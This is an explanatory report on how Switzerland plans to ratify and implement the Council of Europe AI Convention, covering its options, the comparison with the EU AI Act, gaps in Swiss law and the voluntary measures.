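# Switzerland's plan for implementing the Council of Europe AI Convention

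## What did the Federal Council decide, and what does the Convention require?

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence and to adapt Swiss law to it. The treaty's official title is "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", or "the Convention" for short. The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland. It is separate from the European Union, which Switzerland has never joined.

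Switzerland has no AI-specific statute. Its general laws apply to AI, and the federal departments adjust the rules for individual fields as needed. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead covers all sectors and sets duties by level of risk. The Federal Council chose not to copy it. Whether a country can honour the Convention without such a comprehensive AI law depends a good deal on the treaty's wording, which leaves states more freedom in some places than in others.

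### The decision of February 2025

The government had ordered an overview of its options in November 2023, and it made its decision the day it received the finished report. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) published the same day, sets out the decision. Switzerland will incorporate the Convention into its law. Any changes to statutes should be sector-specific as far as possible, for example by amending the law on medical devices or road traffic instead of writing one rule for everybody. Rules for all fields should be limited to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Officials will also develop non-binding measures, such as industry solutions or declarations of commitment by companies. The Swiss Federal Council's press release, *AI regulation* (2025), adds that work on AI rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport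 will continue.

The government named three aims: to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, to protect fundamental rights, "including economic freedom", and to increase public trust in AI. The Swiss constitution guarantees economic freedom as a fundamental right, which covers the freedom to choose an occupation and to run a business. A company that objects to a burdensome AI rule can therefore appeal to the same aim as a job applicant rejected by an algorithm.

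Homburger's *Swiss AI regulation*, a commentary from a Zurich law firm, describes the outcome as tailor-made amendments to existing laws, with no Swiss equivalent of the EU AI Act. That is a fair reading, but "as far as possible" leaves room for rules that apply across sectors. The government told its drafters to concentrate on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, none of which belongs to a single sector. A duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine, for example, would make as much sense in a bank as in a hospital. It is hard to tell how much of the eventual law will be sectoral until a draft exists.

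### What kind of treaty it is

Thomas Schneider, deputy director of Switzerland's OFCOM, chaired the committee that negotiated the Convention, The Swiss Times reported in *Council of Europe committee gives AI a legal framework*. All 46 member states took part. According to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*, the EU, five observer states (including the United States, Canada and Japan) and six other countries (including Argentina and Australia) also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and international organisations were closely involved. The member states' foreign ministers adopted the text in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, Agence Europe reported, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September. OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the report behind the February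 decision, credits Switzerland with "a key role" in the drafting. This is the government's own description, but Schneider's chairmanship supports it.

The Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can affect physical or virtual environments. Whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on whether it infers. A chatbot qualifies, as does a program that scores loan applications from patterns in past data, but a fixed formula in a spreadsheet presumably does not. OFCOM calls the wording practically identical to the definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted in November 2023, so Switzerland would not be adopting an unusual definition.

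A framework convention sets the results and lets each state choose the means. Article 1 of the treaty's German version, the Council of Europe's *Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über künstliche Intelligenz und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, requires each state to adopt or maintain suitable "legislative, administrative or other measures", graded by how severe and how probable the harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law would be. Because states may maintain measures as well as adopt them, existing laws count. The article also allows measures that apply whatever technology is in use, so a general ban on discrimination can serve as an implementing measure even if it doesn't mention AI.

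The Convention obliges a state to achieve the required results and to fill any gaps in existing law, but it does not oblige the state to pass an AI statute. The Federal Office of Justice's (FOJ) *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024) concluded that existing Swiss law would meet only part of the Convention's requirements.

### Principles, duties and exceptions

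The core of the Convention is seven principles, set out in Articles 7 to 13: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. Some bind states more strongly than others. States must have transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk, including requirements for identifying AI-generated content. They need only promote reliability, with measures where appropriate. The article on safe innovation only calls on them to enable controlled test environments, which regulators usually call sandboxes.

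The later articles are more concrete. If a federal office used an AI system to sort asylum applications, and the system had a real influence on who may stay, Switzerland would have to ensure that the system and its use are documented. It would also have to ensure that rejected applicants can learn enough to contest the decision and have an effective way to complain to an authority. Article 16 would also require measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks throughout the system's life. These include monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, tests before first use and after any major change. Article 15 only requires states to "seek to ensure" that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is not a human being.

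The Convention does not ban any use of AI outright. If a government considers a use incompatible with human rights or democracy, Article 16 requires it to assess whether a moratorium, a ban or another suitable measure is needed, but leaves the decision to the government.

Enforcement between states is light. Each party must have at least one independent and impartial oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Each party must also report on its measures to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. If two parties disagree about what the Convention means, they negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice. The Convention creates no court. If Switzerland did little to implement the Convention, it would face questions from the other parties before anything like a judgment under it, although people could still bring cases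 under existing human rights law.

Three exceptions narrow the scope:

- **National security.** A state need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these still respect international law, human rights obligations included, and its democratic institutions.
- **National defence.** This lies outside the treaty altogether, without any such condition.
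- **Research and development.** The Convention leaves out work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory experiment falls outside; a trial of face recognition on passers-by probably would not.

### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3 also determines whose AI the Convention covers, and this is where states have the most choice. A party must apply the Convention to what its public authorities, and private actors working on their behalf, do throughout an AI system's life cycle, from design to retirement. For example, a company that runs a screening system for a ministry is covered in the same way as the ministry.

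Other private actors, such as a bank that scores its own customers or an employer that filters job applications, come under a looser rule. The state must address the risks and impacts of such uses "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of the Convention", and it must declare how it intends to do so. It can either apply Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to private actors as well or take "other appropriate measures". The state submits its declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

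Burkhalter writes in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a briefing from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, that the Convention applies primarily to state actors, and Fintech News Switzerland attributes a similar statement to the government. This correctly describes the Convention's emphasis, but a state must also address the risks private companies create, even if it opts for "other appropriate measures". Under Article 3, it may not use that choice to reduce its existing human rights obligations. The article does not specify how much a state must do about private companies, so this is where a Swiss plan that relies partly on voluntary commitments has the most room and will be most open to dispute.

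The declarations made so far show how differently states can proceed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a register kept by the Dutch government, lists three of them as of October 2026:

| Party | How it will deal with private actors |
|---|---|
| Norway | Applies Chapters II to VI |
| EU | Applies Chapters II to VI, by way of the EU AI Act |
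| Ukraine | Takes other appropriate measures, which it does not specify |

Switzerland made no declaration when it signed, according to the dated log of changes in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*. It will therefore have to make one at ratification. The government's remark about state actors suggests lighter duties for companies, but Switzerland will not have formally committed itself either way until it makes the declaration.

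Because Switzerland is a federation, it must also decide whether to limit the obligations it takes on with respect to its cantons. The 26 cantons run most of the police, schools and hospitals, which are all likely to use AI. Article 33 lets a federal state reserve the right to take on the Convention's obligations only so far as they fit the division of powers between its central government and member states, provided that the central government is fully bound. With this reservation, the federal government would recommend the Convention's provisions to the cantons in fields where they legislate and encourage them to act. This is the only reservation the treaty permits. Switzerland did not make it at signature but can still do so when it ratifies. The FOJ's study and OFCOM's overview did not cover cantonal law, so the Convention's effect on the cantons remains largely unexamined in the federal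 preparatory work.

### From signature to ratification

Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025 (CADE, *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By signing, a state indicates that it intends to join the treaty. General treaty law then obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose before the substantive duties begin.

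The consultation (*Vernehmlassung*) comes next. Cantons, parties, associations and anyone else who wishes can comment on a draft, normally for at least three months. The Federal Council then revises the text and sends it to Parliament, asking it to approve the treaty and pass the accompanying amendments. Both chambers have to agree.

After that, the Convention may go to a popular vote. The constitution allows 50,000 citizens or eight cantons to demand one within 100 days if a treaty contains important legislative provisions or if Switzerland must pass federal statutes to carry it out. The Convention very likely qualifies, since the FOJ found that ratification would require changes to Swiss law. The amended statutes are open to a referendum in any case. The Federal Council can ratify the Convention only after this stage, by depositing a document with the Secretary General of the Council of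 Europe.

Switzerland has signed the Convention but has not yet opened the consultation on implementing it. In February 2025 the Federal Council instructed the Federal Department of Justice and Police to prepare a consultation draft with two other departments by the end of 2026. On 28 October 2026 it took note of an interim report on the work. OFCOM's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated the same day, now gives spring 2027 as the date for the consultation. Neither OFCOM nor Swiss IT Magazine, in *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, gives a reason for the later date, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* still gives the end of 2026. The delay may be small, since a draft finished in late December would hardly have reached the public before the new year.

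OFCOM's list of subjects for the draft changed along with the date and now includes risk assessment in addition to the original four. This may be only a clarification, since the earlier list was not presented as complete, but it brings the announced content closer to Article 16.

On this schedule, ratification before 2028 would be surprisingly quick. The bill will almost certainly go to the new Parliament that Swiss voters elect in October 2027.

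The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Fifteen member states, including Switzerland, have signed, but none had ratified by the October count.

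## Which options were considered, and why was a law like the EU AI Act rejected?

The foreign ministry and the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), which includes OFCOM, prepared the overview report that the Federal Council ordered on 22 November 2023. The German text is *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (BAKOM, 2025); BAKOM is OFCOM's German abbreviation.

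### How officials prepared the options

The government left the outcome open but required officials to build on existing Swiss law, look for approaches compatible with both the Convention and the EU AI Act, and pay particular attention to fundamental rights. In 2019, a working group from several departments had already concluded that Switzerland's general laws were basically sufficient for AI, although some fields needed considerable clarification.

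About 25 federal bodies took part. The FOJ compared Swiss law with the Convention and the EU AI Act, and other officials surveyed the federal offices and reviewed foreign laws. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could present their positions at a series of open meetings. In September 2024 Albert Rösti, who heads DETEC, discussed the options with an advisory board of outside experts, and officials met the conference of cantonal governments.

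Officials had little evidence about business. They sent companies a questionnaire on the effects of the EU AI Act but received very few replies, probably because nobody had much experience of it yet. They also found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market. The report covers developments up to autumn 2024 and only outlines the approaches, so the Federal Council was choosing a general direction rather than a finished design.

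BAKOM's *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024) covers 20 countries on six continents. All of them saw a need to act, but no model clearly prevailed. Canada, Brazil and South Korea were working on laws for all sectors, while the United Kingdom and Israel preferred to regulate sector by sector because the technology changes so quickly. The analysis is inconsistent on the point that mattered most to Switzerland. According to its summary, there was no clear trend towards either model, but according to its conclusion, there was one towards cross-sector rules. Several of the cross-sector examples were still bills, so the evidence for a trend was weak.

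In spring 2024 officials asked 66 federal offices about existing and planned AI rules, and 41 replied. According to BAKOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), 80% of those that replied (about 33 offices, or half of those asked) thought a purely sectoral approach insufficient and a cross-sector one sensible. The overview report makes a weaker claim, that a majority thought the sectoral approach insufficient and 80% did not consider a cross-sector approach unreasonable.

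The offices worried that separate rules would arrive at different times and contradict each other, and that each office would have to build its own expertise. They wanted common answers to common problems, such as how to explain an AI decision, but they were not asking for a Swiss AI Act. They thought each sector should handle the questions specific to it, and some offices were already doing so. The federal police, for example, had put explicit rules on responsible AI into the contract for a new fingerprint identification system.

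### The three approaches

Officials sketched three approaches, each of which goes further than the one before.

The simplest option was to continue regulating AI sector by sector and not ratify the Convention. Each office would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, and Parliament could still adjust cross-sector laws such as the Data Protection Act. Existing bodies would take on any extra tasks, so Switzerland would probably need no new institutions. BAKOM expected this option to cost the least overall but to duplicate legislative work, because every office would have to solve the same problems separately.

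The next approach was to ratify the Convention and close the gaps the FOJ had found, mainly in transparency, impact assessment and oversight. Officials described a minimal and a wider version of this approach.

A minimal implementation would put heavier duties on the state than on companies. Public bodies might have to list the AI systems they use in a public register. The Data Protection Act already gives people a right to know about fully automated decisions that affect them, and Parliament could extend this to partly automated ones. Only public bodies and a limited group of companies would have to carry out impact assessments. Existing supervisors, such as the financial regulator FINMA and the federal data protection commissioner, would check compliance. They would keep their current powers, but under the new rules they might only be able to investigate, not issue binding decisions or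 penalties. An existing office or a network of existing offices would coordinate the work.

This version would apply to companies only where fundamental rights affect, or should in future affect, relations between private parties. Such rights mainly protect people against the state. They usually affect relations between private parties through ordinary statutes, such as the ban on sex discrimination at work.

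A wider implementation would give companies and the state similar, though not necessarily identical, duties. Companies might have to register their AI systems too. More companies would have to assess their systems' impact, in more detail, and perhaps have an authority confirm the result. Supervisors could gain the power to issue decisions and penalties, and the government might create a new coordination office. Parliament could also strengthen protection against discrimination by private parties, which is fragmentary in Swiss law.

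BAKOM, which prepared the decision, thought that either version would need some cross-sector measures and that self-regulation by companies would not be enough. It considered whether to put these measures into existing laws or a new one a question of legislative technique for later, so it did not think the Convention required a separate AI statute.

The most far-reaching approach would add a law on AI products modelled on the EU AI Act. The EU law bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including risk assessment, good-quality data and detailed documentation. Limited-risk systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and the rest are largely unregulated. A Swiss version would have to mirror these risk levels to be compatible with the EU law, and would apply to both companies and public bodies. For this option, BAKOM thought a separate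 statute made sense, because the risk levels, requirements and supervision depend on one another. Switzerland would have to create new supervisory bodies or expand existing ones.

A law like the EU AI Act would be in addition to the measures for the Convention. BAKOM reads the Act as protecting fundamental rights only indirectly and giving individuals few rights of their own. A person who wants to contest an AI decision would therefore still depend largely on other laws.

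Officials did not estimate costs themselves because the approaches were too vague. For a law like the EU AI Act, they cited the EU's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated total compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk systems. Conformity assessments could add another 2–5%. Swiss companies already subject to the EU law would probably have no extra costs. Companies that sell high-risk systems only in Switzerland would face new costs, but BAKOM could not say how many such companies there would be.

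It judged the approaches against the government's three aims roughly as follows:

| Approach | Innovation | Fundamental rights | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue sector by sector | Much freedom for business | Risk of gaps and inconsistent rules | Likely to suffer |
| Ratify, minimal version | More flexible rules for companies | Protected, but less fully | Could grow with effective oversight |
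| Ratify, wider version | More burdens on companies | Protected more fully | Could grow with effective oversight |
| Ratify and follow the EU AI Act | Some limits on business; easier EU access if the EU agrees | Convention measures plus product rules | Could grow if the rules stay clear |

BAKOM did not formally recommend any of the options, but it concluded that the existing legal framework could not satisfactorily meet the three aims, which made carrying on as before hard to defend.

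### What the decision left open

The Federal Council chose to ratify the Convention without adding a product law like the EU AI Act. It did not decide whether the implementation should be minimal or wider. Its remark about state actors and its preference for sector-specific amendments suggest the minimal version, but the subjects it gave the drafters appear in both versions.

The law firm Wenger Vieli argues in *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an* that the chosen approach leaves room for risk-based rules like the EU's, possibly including bans. The Convention would certainly allow such rules, but a law with many of them would be hard to reconcile with the government's stated preference.

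The open question matters most to companies. *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), a commentary from another law firm, Bär & Karrer, points out that the Convention is not self-executing. It does not bind private parties directly or give anyone a claim against them, so a company's new duties will depend on what Parliament writes into Swiss law.

### What copying the EU AI Act would gain

The best argument for a Swiss version of the EU AI Act was trade, because the EU is the main export market for Swiss AI products. For example, if a Swiss company sells a hospital in Munich software that checks X-rays for tumours, the EU law applies to the company regardless of Swiss law. It also applies if the company keeps the software in Zurich and sends Munich only the results, because the law covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. It does not apply if the company sells only to Swiss hospitals for use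 in Switzerland.

Swiss law cannot release an exporter from the EU's rules, but it can affect how much testing the exporter has to pay for. Under the Swiss-EU agreement on mutual recognition of conformity assessments, each side accepts the other's product tests in sectors where both recognise their technical rules as equivalent. A Swiss maker of industrial presses, for example, can have a Swiss body test a machine against Swiss rules and then sell it in both markets without needing a representative in the EU.

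The agreement covers about two-thirds of Swiss-EU trade in industrial goods by value. BAKOM found that the EU AI Act affects products containing AI in 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. AI in these products generally counts as high-risk if existing EU law requires an outside body to test the product.

But the agreement does not cover the requirements of the EU AI Act. Officials thought in 2024 that if the press used AI to stop when it detected a hand, its maker would need the usual test, which a Swiss body could do, and then a second assessment of the AI by a body in the EU. The maker would also have to appoint a representative in the EU for the AI part and print the importer's address on the packaging.

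Copying the EU AI Act would not by itself remove the second assessment, because the EU would also have to agree to extend the recognition agreement to AI. In autumn 2024, BAKOM thought this would be possible only after a wider package of Swiss-EU treaties entered into force, which it expected in 2028 at the earliest.

Matching EU rules gives Swiss companies easier access to the EU market only if the EU agrees, as medical devices show. Switzerland had passed matching legislation by the time the EU's new device rules took effect in May 2021, but the EU refused to update the agreement because negotiations on the institutional side of its relations with Switzerland had made too little progress. The X-ray company therefore already needs a testing body and a representative in the EU. Since equivalent rules did not preserve its easier access, there is little reason to think that a Swiss AI Act alone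 would restore it.

Copying the EU AI Act would impose costs immediately. Swiss companies that do not plan to export would have to meet EU standards, and products from countries without similar laws could face new barriers at the Swiss border. Most businesses that officials consulted were critical of adopting the whole law.

There is still a reasonable case for aligning with EU rules later. If the EU did extend the agreement, equivalent rules would save exporters a second assessment. Alignment might not require a comprehensive AI law, though. BAKOM wrote that, to avoid new trade barriers, Switzerland would have to adapt its product rules in the 12 affected sectors, and it could do at least part of this by amending the laws on machinery, lifts or toys.

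### The EU's new timetable

The EU has since amended the AI Act through a package known as the "digital omnibus" on AI. It received final approval on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*) and entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties for high-risk AI in products, which BAKOM had expected to start in August 2027, will now apply from 2 August 2028. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, will apply from 2 December 2027.

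Other EU duties took effect recently, on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. New bans cover AI that generates non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video must now also meet the EU's transparency rules for synthetic content. A Swiss company that offers an image generator in the EU has to comply with both the bans and the transparency rules.

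The omnibus treats the press and the X-ray software differently. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU moved machinery to "a sectoral approach", in which the Machinery Regulation governs the AI in a machine. The press maker still faces AI requirements. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must reflect the main duties of the EU AI Act. But manufacturers avoid a double assessment. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that this saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year.

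Medical devices got no comparable exemption. According to Mondaq's analysis of the political agreement reached in May, *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, their makers were expected to remain subject to both the device rules and the EU AI Act, but with more time to prepare.

For the Swiss press maker, the changes make a general AI law less useful than it looked in 2024. It now needs Swiss machinery rules that match the EU's, and it needs the EU to recognise them. Recognition may be harder to get, since BAKOM had already warned that the deadlock over medical devices could spread to machinery.

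The delay mainly gives the X-ray company more time. Under the old timetable, its AI duties would have begun in August 2027, before the recognition agreement could have covered them. They now begin in August 2028, which shortens the period without coverage and may eliminate it if the treaty package enters into force as early as BAKOM thought possible.

The omnibus therefore strengthens the Swiss case for waiting. A close copy of the EU AI Act drafted in 2025 would already need revising, and the EU has now chosen sectoral rules for one of the most important product groups. The omnibus does little for Swiss exporters of other high-risk AI products, who still have to prepare for the EU AI Act and cannot yet count on getting the required assessments done in Switzerland.

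## What would have to change in Swiss law, and what is left to voluntary measures?

The FOJ has compared the Convention with Swiss law twice. Its legal baseline analysis of August 2024 found the gaps in transparency, impact assessment and oversight that the drafters now have to close. The FOJ also thought that existing rules could in principle answer the questions AI raises in fields such as copyright, liability and employment law. General rules adopted for the Convention would often help in these fields too. For example, a patient who can find out how a diagnostic system works is in a better position to sue over a wrong diagnosis.

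The FOJ's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025) goes into more detail. It is a set of fact sheets on nine topics for a workshop on 27 October 2025. Most end with open questions, so they show where officials saw gaps but rarely how they would close them.

### Impact assessment and transparency

The FOJ considers the core of Article 16 to be an impact assessment before an AI system is first used and, where necessary, after major changes. The assessment must consider the views of the people concerned, which can mean those affected, outside experts or civil society groups. The Council of Europe's AI committee has written a non-binding method for these assessments, HUDERIA, which each state can adapt.

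Swiss law already has something similar in Article 22 of the Data Protection Act. A company or federal body must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its use of personal data poses a high risk to people's fundamental rights or "personality", the Swiss legal term for interests such as privacy and reputation. The assessment covers the planned use, its risks and the safeguards. The company or body judges for itself whether the risk is high, because the Act only gives examples.

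An organisation that skips the assessment faces no immediate penalty. If the federal data protection commissioner learns of the case, he or she can order an assessment, threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs and stop the processing. But companies very rarely go to the commissioner. A company that still sees a high risk despite its safeguards should normally consult the commissioner, but it may consult its own data protection adviser instead.

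The FOJ concludes that this assessment is not enough for the Convention. It misses systems that use no personal data. For example, a program that predicts burglaries from the time and district of past ones could repeatedly send the police to the same neighbourhood without falling under the Act. The assessment also concentrates on rights closely connected with personal data, such as privacy, and does not directly cover others, such as protection against discrimination, especially in the private sector. The FOJ wants a new assessment to be precise enough to prevent harm without being too cumbersome for practical use or making organisations do the same work twice.

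Swiss law has only scattered rules on transparency. The federal administration must publish the source code of software it develops or commissions, with some exceptions. Published code helps little with machine learning, because neither the code nor the model's parameters readily explain a particular result. Organisations must inform people only when they collect personal data about them, and this duty is not designed for AI. A federal network of AI specialists, CNAI, keeps a list of the administration's AI projects, which offices report voluntarily.

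The FOJ found that Swiss law has no general duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, no rules on labelling AI-generated content and no general duty to enter AI projects in a register. Parliament could most easily do without the register, because the Convention expressly addresses the other two measures, while a register is only one way to make the use of AI visible.

### Discrimination and automated decisions

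In the FOJ's reading, Article 10 of the Convention requires states to protect people against discrimination by AI as effectively as against other discrimination. The article creates no new right to equal treatment. A weakness found throughout Swiss discrimination law therefore does not automatically breach the Convention.

One weakness of Swiss law is that it has no general ban on discrimination between private parties. The ban in the constitution binds the state, and only the rule on equal pay for women and men directly binds private parties. Parliament has instead passed laws on particular kinds of discrimination. The Gender Equality Act covers private employment. The Disability Discrimination Act covers federal jobs, education and some services open to the public, and in late 2024 the Federal Council sent Parliament a revision that would extend it to all employment. Victims not covered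 by these laws may be able to rely on general rules, such as Article 28 of the Civil Code, which protects personality.

AI makes these rights harder to use, because it can be very difficult to find out which criteria produced a result and so to prove discrimination. The FOJ therefore suggests stronger transparency duties and a duty to analyse the risk of discrimination. It also says that stronger anti-discrimination law in general would help, but only "if there is political will to act".

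The Convention goes further than Swiss law on automated decisions. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to contest decisions made by an AI system or based largely on one. Under Article 21 of the Data Protection Act, people have a right to be informed and to give their point of view only if the decision is fully automated. Article 25 also lets them ask for the logic behind such a decision. If a bank's software produces a credit score and an employee then refuses the loan, these rights do not apply. They also protect only individuals, not companies. The FOJ thinks Parliament needs to act on partly automated decisions.

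People have stronger rights against the federal administration than against private companies. A federal office generally has to hear the person concerned, establish the facts itself and give reasons for its decision, whether or not it used software. There are exceptions, for example if the person can lodge an objection with the office afterwards. Private companies have no comparable general duty. An office that cannot explain its software's result will presumably struggle to give adequate reasons, so administrative law already discourages the most opaque systems.

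### Supervision, democracy and bans

Several Swiss authorities already supervise some uses of AI. The data protection commissioner is responsible where personal data is involved, FINMA oversees how banks and insurers manage AI risks, and OFCOM deals with some questions in telecommunications and media. None of them covers everything in the Convention, and the FOJ notes that not all existing supervisors are as independent as Article 26 requires. It does not say which, but an ordinary federal office such as OFCOM seems an obvious candidate because it belongs to a department run by a minister.

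Parliament will have to legislate on oversight even if it creates no new authority, because some institution needs a legal mandate to monitor compliance with the Convention. It could give the task to one or more existing bodies, at the risk of fragmented responsibilities, or set up a federal AI authority. As of October 2025, the government had not decided.

For democracy, by contrast, the FOJ sees no need for immediate changes to the law. Article 5 requires measures to keep AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions and processes, but it leaves states a lot of freedom in choosing them, and Swiss law already offers some protection. Courts can annul a vote if voters could not form their opinions freely, and authorities may have to correct obviously false information that could seriously affect the result. Criminal law covers identity misuse and offences against the will of the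 people. The FOJ still advises keeping a close watch on disinformation and political profiling.

Switzerland bans political advertising on radio and television but does not regulate it online, which leaves a gap. A separate bill that OFCOM is preparing on large online platforms may help a little. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023, since updated) reports that the Federal Council has added AI platforms to the bill after consultation. ICTjournal's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that the Federal Council also plans to make large platforms assess their risks and to ban advertising based on profiling. But these two measures are meant to protect minors, so they may do little about political messages aimed at adults.

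Neither Article 7, on human dignity, nor Article 16(4), on bans and moratoriums, itself prohibits any use of AI, so the FOJ treats bans as mainly a political question. It mentions emotion recognition and social scoring as practices Switzerland might prohibit.

The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) thinks that banning public authorities from certain uses of AI would be largely symbolic. The constitution already forbids them to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis or to violate the core of a right, and Parliament could lift a statutory ban whenever it liked. This probably understates the value of explicit bans, since a police force deciding whether to buy an emotion recognition system would find a clear prohibition more useful than a constitutional test that a court might apply years later. The FOJ does suggest an alternative that would have some practical effect, which is to allow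 certain uses only if Parliament has specifically authorised them. These constitutional limits do not apply to companies, so Parliament would have to write any bans for them into law.

### An illustration: a rejected job applicant

The following case is invented. A 56-year-old accountant applies for a job at a private insurance company in Lucerne. Software trained on the company's past hiring decisions scores 300 applications. A recruiter looks at the scores and invites the top ten applicants to interviews. The accountant receives a standard rejection. Nobody at the company has noticed that the software marks down older applicants.

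| What the accountant needs | Existing rule | Where it stops | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know about the score and the reasons for it | Data Protection Act, Articles 21 and 25 | A recruiter made the final choice | Extend these rights to decisions based largely on AI |
| A check for bias before the company used the software | Data Protection Act, Article 22 | The company judges the risk itself, and discrimination is not directly covered | An impact assessment that includes discrimination |
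| A claim against the company | Civil Code, Article 28; possibly Code of Obligations, Article 328 | No specific ban on age discrimination by private employers | A specific or general ban |
| An authority that can investigate | Data protection commissioner | Responsible for personal data, not discrimination as such | A supervisor with a wider mandate |

Article 28 of the Civil Code is probably the better basis for the accountant's claim, because Article 328 of the Code of Obligations requires employers to protect the personality of their employees, and the accountant never became one. If the software had marked down women instead, the Gender Equality Act would apply. If it had marked down people with disabilities, the Disability Discrimination Act would help against a private employer only if the proposed extension had taken effect.

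The lack of information is the most serious problem in practice. The accountant has no reason to suspect age discrimination and may not even know that the company used a score, so even a strict ban would be hard to enforce. A lawyer could argue that the rejection was fully automated because a recruiter who merely follows the ranking is not really making a decision, but the accountant would first have to know how the recruiter worked.

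More transparency alone would not solve the problem either, because the accountant could have good evidence of age discrimination but only an uncertain claim under the Civil Code. The FOJ's targeted suggestions, transparency and risk analysis, would help with evidence and might prevent the discrimination, but they would not give the accountant a clearer right to compensation.

How much of this applies to a private insurer also depends on how Switzerland uses its freedom under Article 3. The insurer might not have to carry out an impact assessment under the minimal implementation that officials outlined.

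### What the draft will contain

OFCOM lists five subjects for the draft: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. These are largely the areas where the FOJ found gaps. Democracy and bans are not on the list, although a ban could still appear under one of the five subjects.

Most of these rules will have to apply across sectors. A right to an explanation for partly automated decisions makes little sense if it covers decisions about loans but not those about jobs or flats. Swiss IT Magazine's report on the government's interim update gives data protection, transparency and non-discrimination as examples of areas for general rules.

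Supervision and risk assessment could more easily be regulated sector by sector. FINMA, for instance, could check the insurer's hiring software along with its other AI systems. But if Parliament added a risk assessment duty only to selected sectoral laws, other sectors would not be covered, and the Convention's requirements are not limited to particular industries.

Sector-specific law fits some other parts of the Convention better. Article 13 encourages controlled testing, and Swiss law already allows pilot projects in several fields. The Federal Roads Office can exempt trials of automated vehicles from certain rules, and DETEC can authorise pilot projects in the energy sector. Switzerland has hardly developed the narrower kind of sandbox, in which a company tests a product and the regulator corrects any breaches without punishing them. Parliament could add such sandboxes to sectoral laws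 one at a time.

Official texts do not make clear whether the new rules will form a separate act or amend existing laws. OFCOM refers to "a draft act", and the Swiss Federal Chancellery to "a bill on AI regulation". Either phrase could mean a new AI statute or a single bill that amends several existing ones. Such bills are common in Switzerland. In 2024, for example, voters approved one that changed both the Energy Act and the Electricity Supply Act.

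Some of the changes fit easily into existing law. Parliament could extend the rights on automated decisions by amending a few articles of the Data Protection Act. That Act is a less natural place for rules on systems that process no personal data, such as the burglary program, or on labelling AI-generated images of imaginary people. For federal bodies, such rules might fit in the act on electronic means in the administration, which already contains the source code rule. Rules that apply to all companies have no equally natural place, so Parliament might put the remaining duties in a short new act, which could still be far narrower than the EU AI Act.

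### The voluntary measures

DETEC, through OFCOM, coordinates the non-binding measures with the justice, foreign and economic departments. They are to produce an implementation plan that can include sector dialogues, guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments.

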